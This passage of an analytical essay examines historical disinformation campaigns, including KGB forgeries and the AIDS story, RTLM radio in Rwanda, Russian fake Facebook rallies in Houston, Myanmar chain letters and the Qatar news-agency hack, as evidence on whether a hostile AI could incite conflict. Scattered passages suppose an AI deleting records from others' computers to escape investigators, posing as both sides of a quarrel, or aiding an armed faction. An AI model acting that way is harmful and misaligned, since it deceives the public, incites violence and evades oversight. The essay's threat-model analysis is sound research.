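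Those offices sent in suspicious documents and news stories. Analysts looked for slips, such as an outdated numbering system or a place name spelled as a Russian would spell it, and checked whether the message fitted current Soviet propaganda. The group then published what it could prove and sent teams of its members abroad to show officials and journalists how the fakes worked. Its first chairman, Dennis Kux, wanted each case to be strong enough for a grand jury indictment. He had become cautious after a well-informed TASS official picked the group's facts apart at an early press conference.

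His caution saved the group from a bad mistake. In 1983 a tape appeared of a made-up conversation between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The group correctly called it a fake and nearly told a television journalist that the Soviets were behind it. But plenty of evidence that a recording is fake may reveal very little about who made it, and in January 1984 the British band Crass admitted to having made the tape in its recording studio.

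Evidence also counted for less when the forger was a friendly government. After Israeli officials forged a transcript about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the Working Group drafted a press statement, but its superiors told it to "go away and shut up". The FBI's representatives were also quiet at first, which Schoen and Lamb put down to a fear of getting ahead of policy, especially after COINTELPRO.

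Soviet claims about AIDS were much harder to counter than the Klan letters. On 17 July 1983 the Patriot, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used as an outlet, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" claiming that AIDS came from weapons research at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory in Maryland. Some gay Americans already suspected that their government had made the virus. Black Americans knew that public health officials had watched Black men in Tuskegee suffer from syphilis for decades without giving them effective treatment. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage explains that the KGB took up these rumours and added Fort Detrick as the location.

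The story had a second use in Africa. Western scientists thought, correctly, that the virus had originated there, and many Africans felt that the West was blaming them for the epidemic. An American origin was a welcome alternative. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* describes documents from the Bulgarian archives that show the KGB asking Bulgaria's secret service for help in September 1985. A Soviet weekly published the claim the next month. In 1986 a study by a retired East German biologist, Jakob Segal, and his wife Lilli made it look scientific, and journalists picked it up at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. In 1987 the story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet press and spread to over 80 countries in 30 languages.

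The Working Group published a detailed rebuttal that summer. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held up a heavily marked copy in front of the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and complained that it nourished hatred of his country. Within days the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story, and Soviet scientists did so in November. Schoen and Lamb count this among the group's biggest successes. But Gorbachev was also preparing for a summit with Reagan and had other reasons to end the dispute.

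People still believed the story after the disavowal. East German intelligence officers told their allies that they had helped to pay for a film featuring the Segals, which West German television showed in 1989. The film's creators deny this. Russia's intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992. Even so, Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick. Selvage cites an estimate that the Mbeki government's delay in providing effective drugs contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. No one can know how much of that traces back to the KGB, because Mbeki also found other false theories on the internet.

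| Campaign | First known message | Public exposure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI letters and cartoons about the Panthers | Early 1969 | First clue in March 1971, full account in April 1976 | 2 years, then 7 years |
| KGB letters from the "Klan" | Early July 1984 | Suspicion on 11 July, accusation on 6 August | Days, then about a month |
| Soviet AIDS story | July 1983 | Detailed rebuttal in summer 1987, Russian admission in 1992 | 4 years, then 9 years |

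The Klan letters were the easiest to expose in time, because they went to a small number of officials who could ring Los Angeles to check, and the FBI happened to have a source among the forgers. The AIDS story was harder to expose because it reached the general public, and refuting it required research on a virus that scientists had only just begun to understand. Selvage thinks that years of steady exposure put pressure on the Soviet Union to limit its disinformation, and he notes that countries such as Estonia now do similar work. But the Soviets were still producing new forgeries in 1987, six years after the Working Group began.

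### What the forgers needed

The FBI and the KGB both looked for grievances that already existed, but the FBI was much better informed about them. It had informants in the groups it was trying to divide, so it knew when a truce was forming and could find out how members had reacted to its last cartoon. The KGB had to rely on common knowledge about American racism, which was enough to make its letters frightening but not convincing.

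A false sender also has to be someone the target would expect to hear from. Cleaver assumed that the anonymous letter came from Matthews, a party colleague who travelled to Algiers, and he acted on it. The Klan had no reason to write to an Olympic committee in Sri Lanka. A modern language model could easily remove the bad grammar and the stray hyphen, but it would not have fixed the odd choice of recipients, which was at least as revealing to the CIA's analysts. Fake personas on social media have since made it easier for one sender to pose as both sides of a quarrel.

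How much secrecy a campaign needs depends on what its organisers want people to believe. The Klan letters could work only while the recipients thought the Klan had written them. People who already distrusted the American government could go on believing the AIDS story after learning that the KGB had spread it, because they still had their reasons for distrust.

Analysts learned a good deal from the letters alone, but the proof always came from inside the organisation responsible, through a KGB source, stolen FBI files or the archives of a fallen government. An AI acting for itself would have no colleague who might inform on it. Investigators would have to find whatever records it had left on other people's computers before it used its access to those machines to delete them.

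## Radio in Rwanda: incitement and reconciliation

The FBI and the KGB sent their letters to small numbers of people, and nobody could measure what those people would have done without the letters. There is better evidence about the effects of a radio station that urged Rwandans to kill their Tutsi neighbours in 1994, because hills blocked its signal in some villages but not others. Ten years later, a psychologist tested whether a radio drama could help reconcile Rwandans. Her results suggest a way to make propaganda like the station's less effective.

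### The station

Most Rwandans were Hutu, and about a tenth were Tutsi. The Tutsi had once been the ruling elite, but after independence in 1962 Hutu politicians ran a one-party state, and repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 an army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with the RPF in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down his plane, and within days Hutu extremists had seized the government. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians then killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, as well as many moderate Hutu, before the RPF won the war in July.

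Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993. It was nominally private, but extremist politicians had set it up and the president backed it. One founder, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the state agency that regulated the media. He wrote editorials for RTLM and scripts for its journalists. The station played pop music, took calls from listeners and passed on gossip. Dissent's *Echoes of Violence* credits its popularity to a mixture of virulence, humour and style. Its only national rival, the government's Radio Rwanda, was stilted and widely distrusted. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played nothing but classical music while RTLM reported the news.

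Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, summarises how the broadcasts changed after the president's death. Before it, presenters told Rwandan history as a story of Tutsi oppressing Hutu. They called the rebels *inyenzi* (cockroaches), often used the word for all Tutsi, and accused particular families of helping the RPF. Afterwards, presenters openly called for the killing of Tutsi civilians. They named people, and killers later found many of them. Sometimes presenters also said where to look for people or read out the licence plates of cars people were trying to escape in.

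Presenters used fear to make all this sound like self-defence. They described rebel atrocities and claimed that Tutsi neighbours were part of a plot to rule over the Hutu. They also threatened Hutu listeners by treating anyone who refused to take part as an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible because soldiers and militias were killing Hutu opponents. The broadcasts also made clear that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott points out in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) that such information could sway a listener who considered only what he stood to gain or lose, whether or not the insults made him hate anyone. Some killers later said that what they had cared about was the cattle and sheet metal they took home.

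### An estimate from the hills

RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and another in the capital, Kigali. Its founders probably chose places where they expected a receptive audience, so villages with good reception might have been more violent anyway. To address this problem, Yanagizawa-Drott used differences in reception that nobody had chosen, such as when a hilltop blocks the signal to one of two villages at the same altitude and distance from a transmitter.

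He used radio engineers' software to predict the signal in each 90-metre-square patch of land, and calculated what share of each village could receive the station. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude and how much the altitude varied. After those adjustments, villages with better reception did not differ significantly from the others on any characteristic he could check.

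Since nobody had recorded who took part in the killing, he counted prosecutions in the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda created to try genocide suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. His sample covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. In simplified form, his equation was

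log h = βr + (adjustments for terrain, distance and commune),

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1. The estimate of β was about 0.5. Full reception therefore multiplied participation by about e^0.5, or 1.65, compared with no reception at all.

Militia violence was also higher in villages where more people within ten kilometres could hear RTLM, even after he allowed for reception in the village itself. He found no such spillover for individual violence, and none from villages more than ten kilometres away. In interviews, killers described young militiamen arriving by car from the surrounding area to lead the larger attacks and pressuring local men to join in, which may explain the spillover.

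Yanagizawa-Drott then used the equations to estimate how many people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

(The figures are rounded, so the rows do not add up exactly.) He attributes about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members to spillovers and only 6,000 to radio reception in their own villages. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls that assumption speculative.

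The ten per cent figure partly reflects how few people could hear the station. The average village had reception across less than a fifth of its area, and only 104 villages in the sample had it across half or more. With a better signal, the same message might have done more harm.

Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether radio of any kind might have affected the later trials, for instance by telling victims how to bring a case. He found that reception of Radio Rwanda had no significant effect on prosecutions. That station had been much less extreme than RTLM during the genocide and was the only one operating in the country in the years after it. He also used a household survey, which did not depend on the courts, and found higher mortality among the children of surviving women where RTLM's reception was better.

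The broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to school. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, the estimated effect of full reception was about half as large. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this may be because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. But the education figures are for whole communes, and differences in schooling, unlike the differences in reception caused by the hills, were not close to random, so the evidence for this result is weaker than for the main one.

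### Recruitment in person

*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, by the political scientist Scott Straus, condenses an article he published in 2007, before Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. Straus disputes the popular view that Rwandans heard orders on the radio and picked up machetes. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men who went from house to house or came to a market or a bar.

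These men may have lied, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, and few of them did. Straus also found that most of the killing took place before early May, while the most consistently inflammatory broadcasts in the surviving transcripts date from mid-May onwards. This evidence is weaker, because only four of the 34 transcripts definitely come from the first month and eleven have no date. The tribunal that tried RTLM's founders listed about ten cases, mostly around Kigali, in which killers attacked people or places that a broadcast had named. Straus notes that even twenty times as many would be a small fraction of all the attacks.

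In his account, control of the state drove the genocide. Extremists commanded key army units and the militias, and sent people into the countryside to overrule or remove local officials who were trying to keep the peace. In Maraba, a commune in the south, there was no killing for nearly two weeks after the president's death. The killing began the day after the country's new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. RTLM's signal was poor there, so the case shows that organisers could carry out the killing without it, though it may have made a difference elsewhere.

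Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. Straus thinks radio had a "marginal but real" effect, encouraging some local leaders and showing everyone else who was in charge. The prisoners who said radio had incited them were also more likely to have led attacks. If a militia leader heard RTLM, walked to the next village and recruited a farmer, the farmer would truthfully tell Straus that a man at his door had persuaded him, while Yanagizawa-Drott would count his recruitment as a spillover effect of the broadcasts. An estimate that RTLM added ten per cent is also compatible with the view that the genocide would have happened without the station.

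Danning, who wrote his paper while working for an American free-speech organisation, doubts the estimate itself. Reception in a village shows only roughly who listens, because people carry radios to the fields, gather where the signal is good, and repeat what they hear. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then came down and told people the news. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people lived where they could hear RTLM.

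If people in villages without a signal often heard the broadcasts anyway, the difference between villages with and without a signal would shrink, and the study would understate RTLM's effect. Errors that follow a pattern would be a more serious problem. For example, the government had been moving families to hillsides or valley floors, and reception is worse in valleys. If the terrain also influenced which location a family chose, the errors could bias the estimate in either direction.

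Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's equation to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this with a hundred random divisions of the data. The equation picked out the more violent of two villages 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it. This should lower confidence in the estimate, but such a test could easily miss a real effect of this size, since an ordinary difference in reception changed participation by only about 12 per cent and villages differed for many other reasons.

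The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM's coverage and killing. Her comparison averages out the differences between villages within a commune, which Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on. Her earlier work found that the violence began sooner in communes with better coverage. The ten per cent figure is therefore uncertain, but the claim that RTLM increased participation to some extent has support from both sides of the dispute.

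### A drama about two villages

In 2004 LaBenevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, launched the radio soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). In it, two communities fall out when land runs short and the government favours one of them. The less favoured community attacks the other, and people die or flee. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, defying leaders who want war. The writers never mentioned Hutu or Tutsi, because the authorities would have censored it.

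In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama in 12 communities, with 40 adults in each. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to listen to *Musekeweya* and the other to *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants visited with a portable stereo and played that month's four episodes to the group. Both sets of listeners had the same company, drinks and amount of entertainment, so only the programme differed.

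Paluck distinguished people's own beliefs from social norms, meaning what they think others do or ought to do. A man may privately see nothing wrong with marrying a Tutsi but still forbid his son to do it because he thinks no respectable family would allow it.

The drama did little to change beliefs. One of its main lessons was that mass violence builds up through small steps, but its listeners were no more likely than the health group to agree, or to think that bystanders share responsibility for evil. Many participants answered from experience, and some remembered standing unarmed and unable to stop a group of killers. The drama's listeners were slightly less hopeful than the health group that people can recover from trauma.

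Norms did change. If someone would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of listening to *Musekeweya* lowered it to about 40 per cent. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should voice disagreement and talk about painful experiences.

The best evidence comes from how Paluck saw people behave when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, her team gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and let the group decide how to share them. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local official, and everyone agreed. In the reconciliation groups, people were more likely to object that they could look after it together or elect someone to do so. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions across the six reconciliation groups and one across the six health groups. The counts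 were the same for comments about the group's ability to cooperate.

The study had only six communities on each side, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted. The questionnaire also separated norms from beliefs less cleanly than the theory does. One question about norms asked whether people advised their own children to marry within their group, which sounds much like a question about personal opinion. The argument over the stereo avoids that problem because it showed whether people challenged the first proposal.

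### Norms as a defence

Paluck connects her result with studies of the genocide, which found that many killers did not act out of personal hatred. Officials, neighbours and the media had made killing seem acceptable and even necessary. If that is right, someone could start a conflict without persuading most people to hate. It may be enough to convince them that everyone else has already chosen a side and that refusing to join in is dangerous.

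Defenders who only correct false claims would then miss part of the problem. A Hutu farmer might have doubted every word about a Tutsi plot and still joined a roadblock because he thought all his neighbours would. Seeing some of them refuse might have helped him more than a rebuttal. Trusted local people can show others that not everyone agrees by refusing openly. Militias in Rwanda killed people who objected, so open refusal works best before anyone has the power to punish dissent. The same finding matters for research on persuasion, because researchers who measured only beliefs would have concluded that *Musekeweya* had failed.

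Taking a broadcaster off the air is a more direct defence. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. No country jammed the station. Everyone knew who was behind it, so attribution wasn't the obstacle. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is roughly right, the refusal was a terrible mistake, though he doesn't account for other ways the extremists might have spread their message. Jamming would have had to begin within days, because so much of the killing happened in April.

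### What RTLM had behind it

RTLM's promise that killers would go unpunished was believable because the people making it controlled the army and the courts, and its threats were believable because militias were carrying them out. When the station named someone, armed men were already at the roadblocks. Myanmar's military, which later spread hatred on Facebook, also had soldiers who could carry out violence.

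An AI that can only send messages has none of this. It could forge a promise in a government's name, but the first arrests would show that the promise was false. Its best chance would be to help a faction that already had weapons and wanted to use them. The spillovers Yanagizawa-Drott found suggest that it might not need a large audience, because a few organised men who believed the message could recruit the rest in person. It is therefore much more plausible that messages could push groups into conflict in a country with active militias and a collapsing peace agreement than in one where the police still arrest people for murder.

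## Fake accounts on both sides of a conflict: Houston 2016 and Myanmar 2017

The FBI's Chicago office considered sending warnings to both the Blackstone Rangers and the Black Panthers, but wrote only to the Rangers. On social media one operator can easily write to both sides, because each side sees an account that appears to be on its side. Russian operatives did this in Texas in 2016, and Myanmar's military reportedly did it in 2017. The rallies in Texas ended in a shouting match. The messages in Myanmar circulated nearly two weeks into a military campaign that drove hundreds of thousands of people out of the country.

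### Two rallies outside a mosque

The Internet Research Agency was an organisation in St Petersburg whose employees pretended to be Americans online. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had close ties to Vladimir Putin. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan report *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (October 2019) concluded that the Russian government had assigned the agency its work.

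The agency ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, which promoted Texas leaving the United States, and another called United Muslims of America. Heart of Texas advertised a rally against the "Islamization of Texas" for noon on 21 May 2016, outside a Houston mosque that had recently opened a library. United Muslims of America advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other rally.

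Promoting both events cost $200. The Committee recorded that the crowds exchanged verbal attacks, but it gave no turnout figures. The Houston Press, a local newspaper, reported about 10 anti-Islam protesters and 60 counter-protesters, while an organiser told the television station KHOU that about 135 people had come to oppose the rally. Nobody from Heart of Texas attended. According to the news site ThinkProgress, some of the anti-Islam protesters brought heavy weapons. Police were there, and no physical fighting broke out.

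Heart of Texas eventually had more than 250,000 followers, so a dozen protesters would be about one follower in 20,000. It isn't clear that the Muslim page brought anybody. Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, describes a study in which University of Texas researchers interviewed counter-protesters, organisers and journalists. Interviewees said local activists had seen the anti-Islam event and used their existing networks to organise against it. The researchers couldn't interview the anti-Islam protesters, so the study can't show whether those people would have found another occasion to protest.

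The agency may therefore have needed to provoke only one side. One counter-protester, who had appeared in a photograph on the front page of the New York Times, laughed on later learning of the Russian role. The protester had come to oppose hateful people, and those people were real. Exposing the organiser would probably do little to end such a quarrel.

John Kelly, a social media researcher who advised the Committee, said the agency's intention was "kind of like arming two sides in a civil war" so that they would fight each other first. A hostile AI might have the same aim. However, the agency supplied no weapons, and the few people who brought their own didn't use them.

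### The agency's wider campaign

The $200 leaves out nearly everything that made the rallies possible. The agency's operations cost about $1.25 million a month. It had sent two employees to the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence, and in 2015 it tried to draw a crowd in New York by offering free hot dogs. Its staff spent months building pages that people followed for other reasons, such as pride in Texas, before using them to promote protests.

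The Committee counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans on its platform came into contact with posts from the agency's pages between 2015 and 2017. The advertisements reached only about 11.4 million people, and nobody saw roughly a quarter of the ads. Instagram users engaged with the agency's posts 187 million times, more than twice as often as Facebook users did, although journalists had paid much less attention to Instagram.

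About two-thirds of the agency's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and the Committee found that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. Before the election, its posts almost always favoured Donald Trump. Afterwards, it became more active and promoted rallies in New York both for and against him.

Facebook found at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted. About 62,500 users said they would attend one, an average of about 480 per event. If Houston was at all typical, these figures seem a poor guide to how many people came. The number of people who saw a post may be an equally poor guide to its influence.

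### Effects on American opinion

The best evidence on influence comes from people whose opinions researchers were already following. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. The users answered questions in April 2016 and shortly before the November election, then reported how they had voted.

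On eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, respondents gave their own position on a scale from 0 to 100 and said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood. In simplified form, the analysis fitted the equation

y₂ − y₁ = a + b log(x + 1) + (adjustments),

where y₁ and y₂ are a person's first and last answers and x is the number of posts from Russian accounts in that person's feed. If b is near zero, people with many such posts changed their answers about as much as people with none. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as upbringing.

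One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian posts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

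Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relation between these posts and changes in opinions, perceived polarisation or votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a relation larger than 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. On a scale where it was 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points.) For voting, they estimated a change of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

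This is good evidence that the agency's tweets did not change many users' minds about policies or candidates, but much weaker evidence about whether they set people against each other. The study measured polarisation by how far apart respondents placed Trump and Clinton on the issues. Someone could place the candidates as far apart in October as in April, yet have come to hate their neighbours in the meantime. The measure could not detect this hostility, known as affective polarisation, which matters more to the argument about a hostile AI.

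Because exposure was uneven, the results depend heavily on about 15 people (one per cent of the 1,496), most of whom were already committed Republicans. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the relation could have been different if other people had seen the posts.

A survey of this size would probably also miss rare but serious acts. If the posts had moved one American adult in 10,000 to commit violence, that would be about 24,000 people, enough for a national emergency. But a random sample of 1,496 would have an 86 per cent chance of including none of them (0.9999¹⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.86), and the average opinion in the sample would hardly change. As in Rwanda, a few violent people could do great harm even if most people's opinions stayed the same.

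The study also left out Facebook and Instagram and could not measure the effect of images and videos. The first survey took place more than a year after the agency began posting on those two platforms, so the agency may already have influenced the answers. Because nobody assigned the posts at random, the results can't establish cause and effect.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that foreign campaigns may succeed through the reaction they provoke. Americans argued for years about whether Russia had helped to elect their president. The discovery of the agency's campaign could have divided them more than its tweets did, and comparing users who saw more of the posts with users who saw fewer would not reveal this.

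### Warnings to Buddhists and Muslims

Myanmar is mostly Buddhist, and the Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of the country. According to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Facebook Fans the Flames of Violence Against the Rohingya*, mass violence against them began on 25 August 2017. It followed attacks by Rohingya militants on military outposts. About 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement* gives a United Nations panel's figure of at least 10,000 dead.

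The military had been preparing public opinion for years. In a New York Times investigation, *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, with Posts from Myanmar's Military*, Mozur (2018) reported that as many as 700 people worked on the military's secret Facebook operation. They built large followings for pages about pop stars, models and a wounded army sniper, then added false stories about Muslims. Other fake accounts spread the posts and shouted down critics. Some posts showed photographs of corpses and falsely blamed the Rohingya for the deaths.

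In early September two chain letters spread through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. According to a description reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one told Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other told Muslims to expect violence from Buddhist nationalists on the same day. News Sniffer's *A War of Words Puts Facebook at the Center of Myanmar’s Rohingya* quotes a teacher in Mandalay who ordered his family to stay indoors.

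Such messages can cause trouble even among people who want peace. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the news site Vox that the messages urged each side to arm itself and go to a particular place (reprinted in 24newscafe, 2018). A Buddhist who did so to protect his temple would have looked to a Muslim neighbour like the attacker Muslims had been warned about, and each group's precautions would have seemed to confirm the other's fears.

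Zuckerberg also said Facebook's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter that they were the "system". They had emailed the company on Saturday 9 September, three days after the messages began circulating. Messenger had no button for reporting a message, at least in Myanmar. The organizations said the messages had caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents but no bloodshed, and they gave local peacebuilding and interfaith groups much of the credit for preventing worse. Facebook apologised for not making clear who had first reported the messages.

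The evidence about who sent the warnings is weaker. Mozur attributes them to the military's intelligence arm, citing two unnamed people. Facebook found in 2017 that fake accounts were deliberately spreading the warnings, but did not look for a link to the military at the time. In October 2018 it confirmed many details of the military's wider operation and removed supposed entertainment pages with 1.3 million followers. This makes the two sources' account more believable but does not prove it.

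Facebook had already acted against the military in August, when it barred 20 individuals and organisations (WRAL, *In Myanmar, a Facebook Blackout Brings More Anger Than a Genocide Charge*, 2018). In the same week, the United Nations fact-finding mission recommended that Myanmar's top commanders stand trial for genocide. *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek, 2018) reports that the mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. The mission's lead investigator said Facebook had played a "determining role" (Kissane, *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*). But the request for a study suggests that nobody had yet measured that role, so his phrase is a well-informed judgement.

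### Why Myanmar was more dangerous

The results in Houston and Myanmar are more similar than they first appear if one looks only at the effects of the messages sent to both sides. The Houston campaign led to insults, and the Myanmar campaign led to widespread fear and a few violent incidents. The chain letters in Myanmar can't have started the expulsion of the Rohingya, because soldiers were already carrying it out and didn't need the letters to do so.

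The years of one-sided propaganda may have mattered more. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), an account by Myanmar digital rights activists, describes how the public had learned to fear Muslims before the army's operation began. Most people accepted the official story that the Rohingya were terrorists. That probably made the operation easier, though the army might have gone ahead anyway.

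Armed force is the clearest difference between the cases. The Internet Research Agency commanded nobody in Texas, and the local police wanted to keep the peace. In Myanmar, the military ran the propaganda and also did the killing. RTLM in Rwanda also had armed force on its side. The researchers Mozur spoke to thought the September warnings were meant to make both communities feel that only the military could protect them, which would be useful to an army during such an operation.

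Recent violence also made the warnings easier to believe. Riots between Buddhists and Muslims had killed many people in 2012 and 2013. In 2014 a false story about a rape was shared on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. By contrast, few people in Houston had ever seen a fight outside a mosque.

Many of Myanmar's 18 million internet users thought Facebook *was* the internet, so someone who doubted a message there often had nowhere else to check it. Independent reporting was also dangerous. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) reports that the authorities arrested two Reuters journalists in December 2017 who were investigating a massacre of Rohingya men and boys, and that a court later sentenced them to seven years in prison. Americans had far more sources of news, as the feeds in Eady and colleagues' study show.

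However, a free press did not expose the Houston operation in time. Local stations covered the rallies live without finding out who had organised them. The Houston Press emailed Heart of Texas beforehand and got a reply from a supposed spokesman. Reporters could have quickly discredited a rumour that armed Muslims were about to attack the city, but the rallies were real and only the organiser was fake, so they had much less to check.

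Moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, was also much weaker in Burmese. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in May 2014 and four by November 2015, when it had 7.5 million users in the country. In 2017 it still had no software that could detect dangerous posts in Burmese. Local groups had been warning the company since 2012. A manager told them that reviewers dealt with reports within six hours on average, but the groups' own data later showed a median of about 48 hours.

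More reviewers would probably have helped against the chain letters, which made false and frightening claims in plain words. Extra reviewers would have helped less in Houston, because an invitation to "Save Islamic Knowledge" looks harmless to a moderator who doesn't know who wrote it. Facebook had plenty of English-speaking staff, and the agency had paid for almost all of its advertisements in roubles, but Facebook did not warn the public about them until September 2017, sixteen months after the rallies.

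Both operators needed a large paid staff, a cost that AI-run accounts could reduce, though such accounts would not supply an army.

Writing to both sides also carries a risk for the sender that ordinary propaganda does not, because somebody may see both messages. A monk and an imam who compared their phones in September 2017 would have seen that both had been warned of an attack on the same day. They could have called for calm without knowing who sent the warnings. Local groups in Myanmar reported the messages as dangerous within three days, thirteen months before the New York Times named the military as the sender.

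## False statements between governments: Qatar 2017

In May 2017 somebody broke into the website of Qatar's state news agency and published fake, inflammatory remarks in the emir's name. This falsehood was aimed at governments, whereas the chain letters in Myanmar went to ordinary people. Twelve days after the break-in, four Arab states broke off relations with Qatar. This is a rare real example of the method in Clymer's scenario, in which an AI starts a war with false evidence. The Gulf dispute did not lead to war, though, and some of the governments that punished Qatar may have known that the remarks were fake.

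### The remarks and the blockade

On 24 May a story on the Qatar News Agency's website quoted a speech by the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift*, the remarks expressed support for Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas and, oddly, for their enemy Israel. The remarks also criticised attempts to isolate Iran. Donald Trump had just visited Saudi Arabia, Iran's main rival in the region, so the speech looked like a rebuff to him and his hosts.

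The Qatari government said it sent out alerts within 45 minutes to explain that hackers had planted the story, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept treating the speech as real. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties. They then barred Qatari planes and ships, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land crossing. Within a week Iran had sent five planes of food, so the blockade pushed Qatar towards the country its neighbours wanted it to shun.

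The dispute lasted three years and seven months. Saudi Arabia and Qatar reached a settlement on 5 January 2021, and the UAE agreed to restore ties the next day. The Qatari and Emirati embassies did not reopen until June 2023.

### The accusation against the UAE

On 16 July 2017 the Washington Post reported that unnamed American intelligence officials blamed the UAE for the hack. The Independent carried the story in *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval, according to US intelligence*. The officials said newly analysed information showed that senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The officials did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else to do it.

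The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that his country "had no role whatsoever", and DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) quotes the minister Anwar Gargash calling the newspaper report untrue. *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, describes the report as unequivocal proof of the crime. The accusation is credible, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the report relies on anonymous officials from one government and outsiders could not examine the intelligence behind it.

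The identification of a likely culprit also came nearly six weeks after the break in relations, and it did not end the blockade, which continued for more than three years afterwards.

### Cause or pretext

The officials' account describes the remarks as "sparking" the crisis, whereas the Daily Mirror (2017), summarising the same newspaper report, calls the false story a pretext. If the remarks caused the crisis, the four states would have kept up relations without them, but a pretext implies that the states wanted a break anyway and used the best excuse available.

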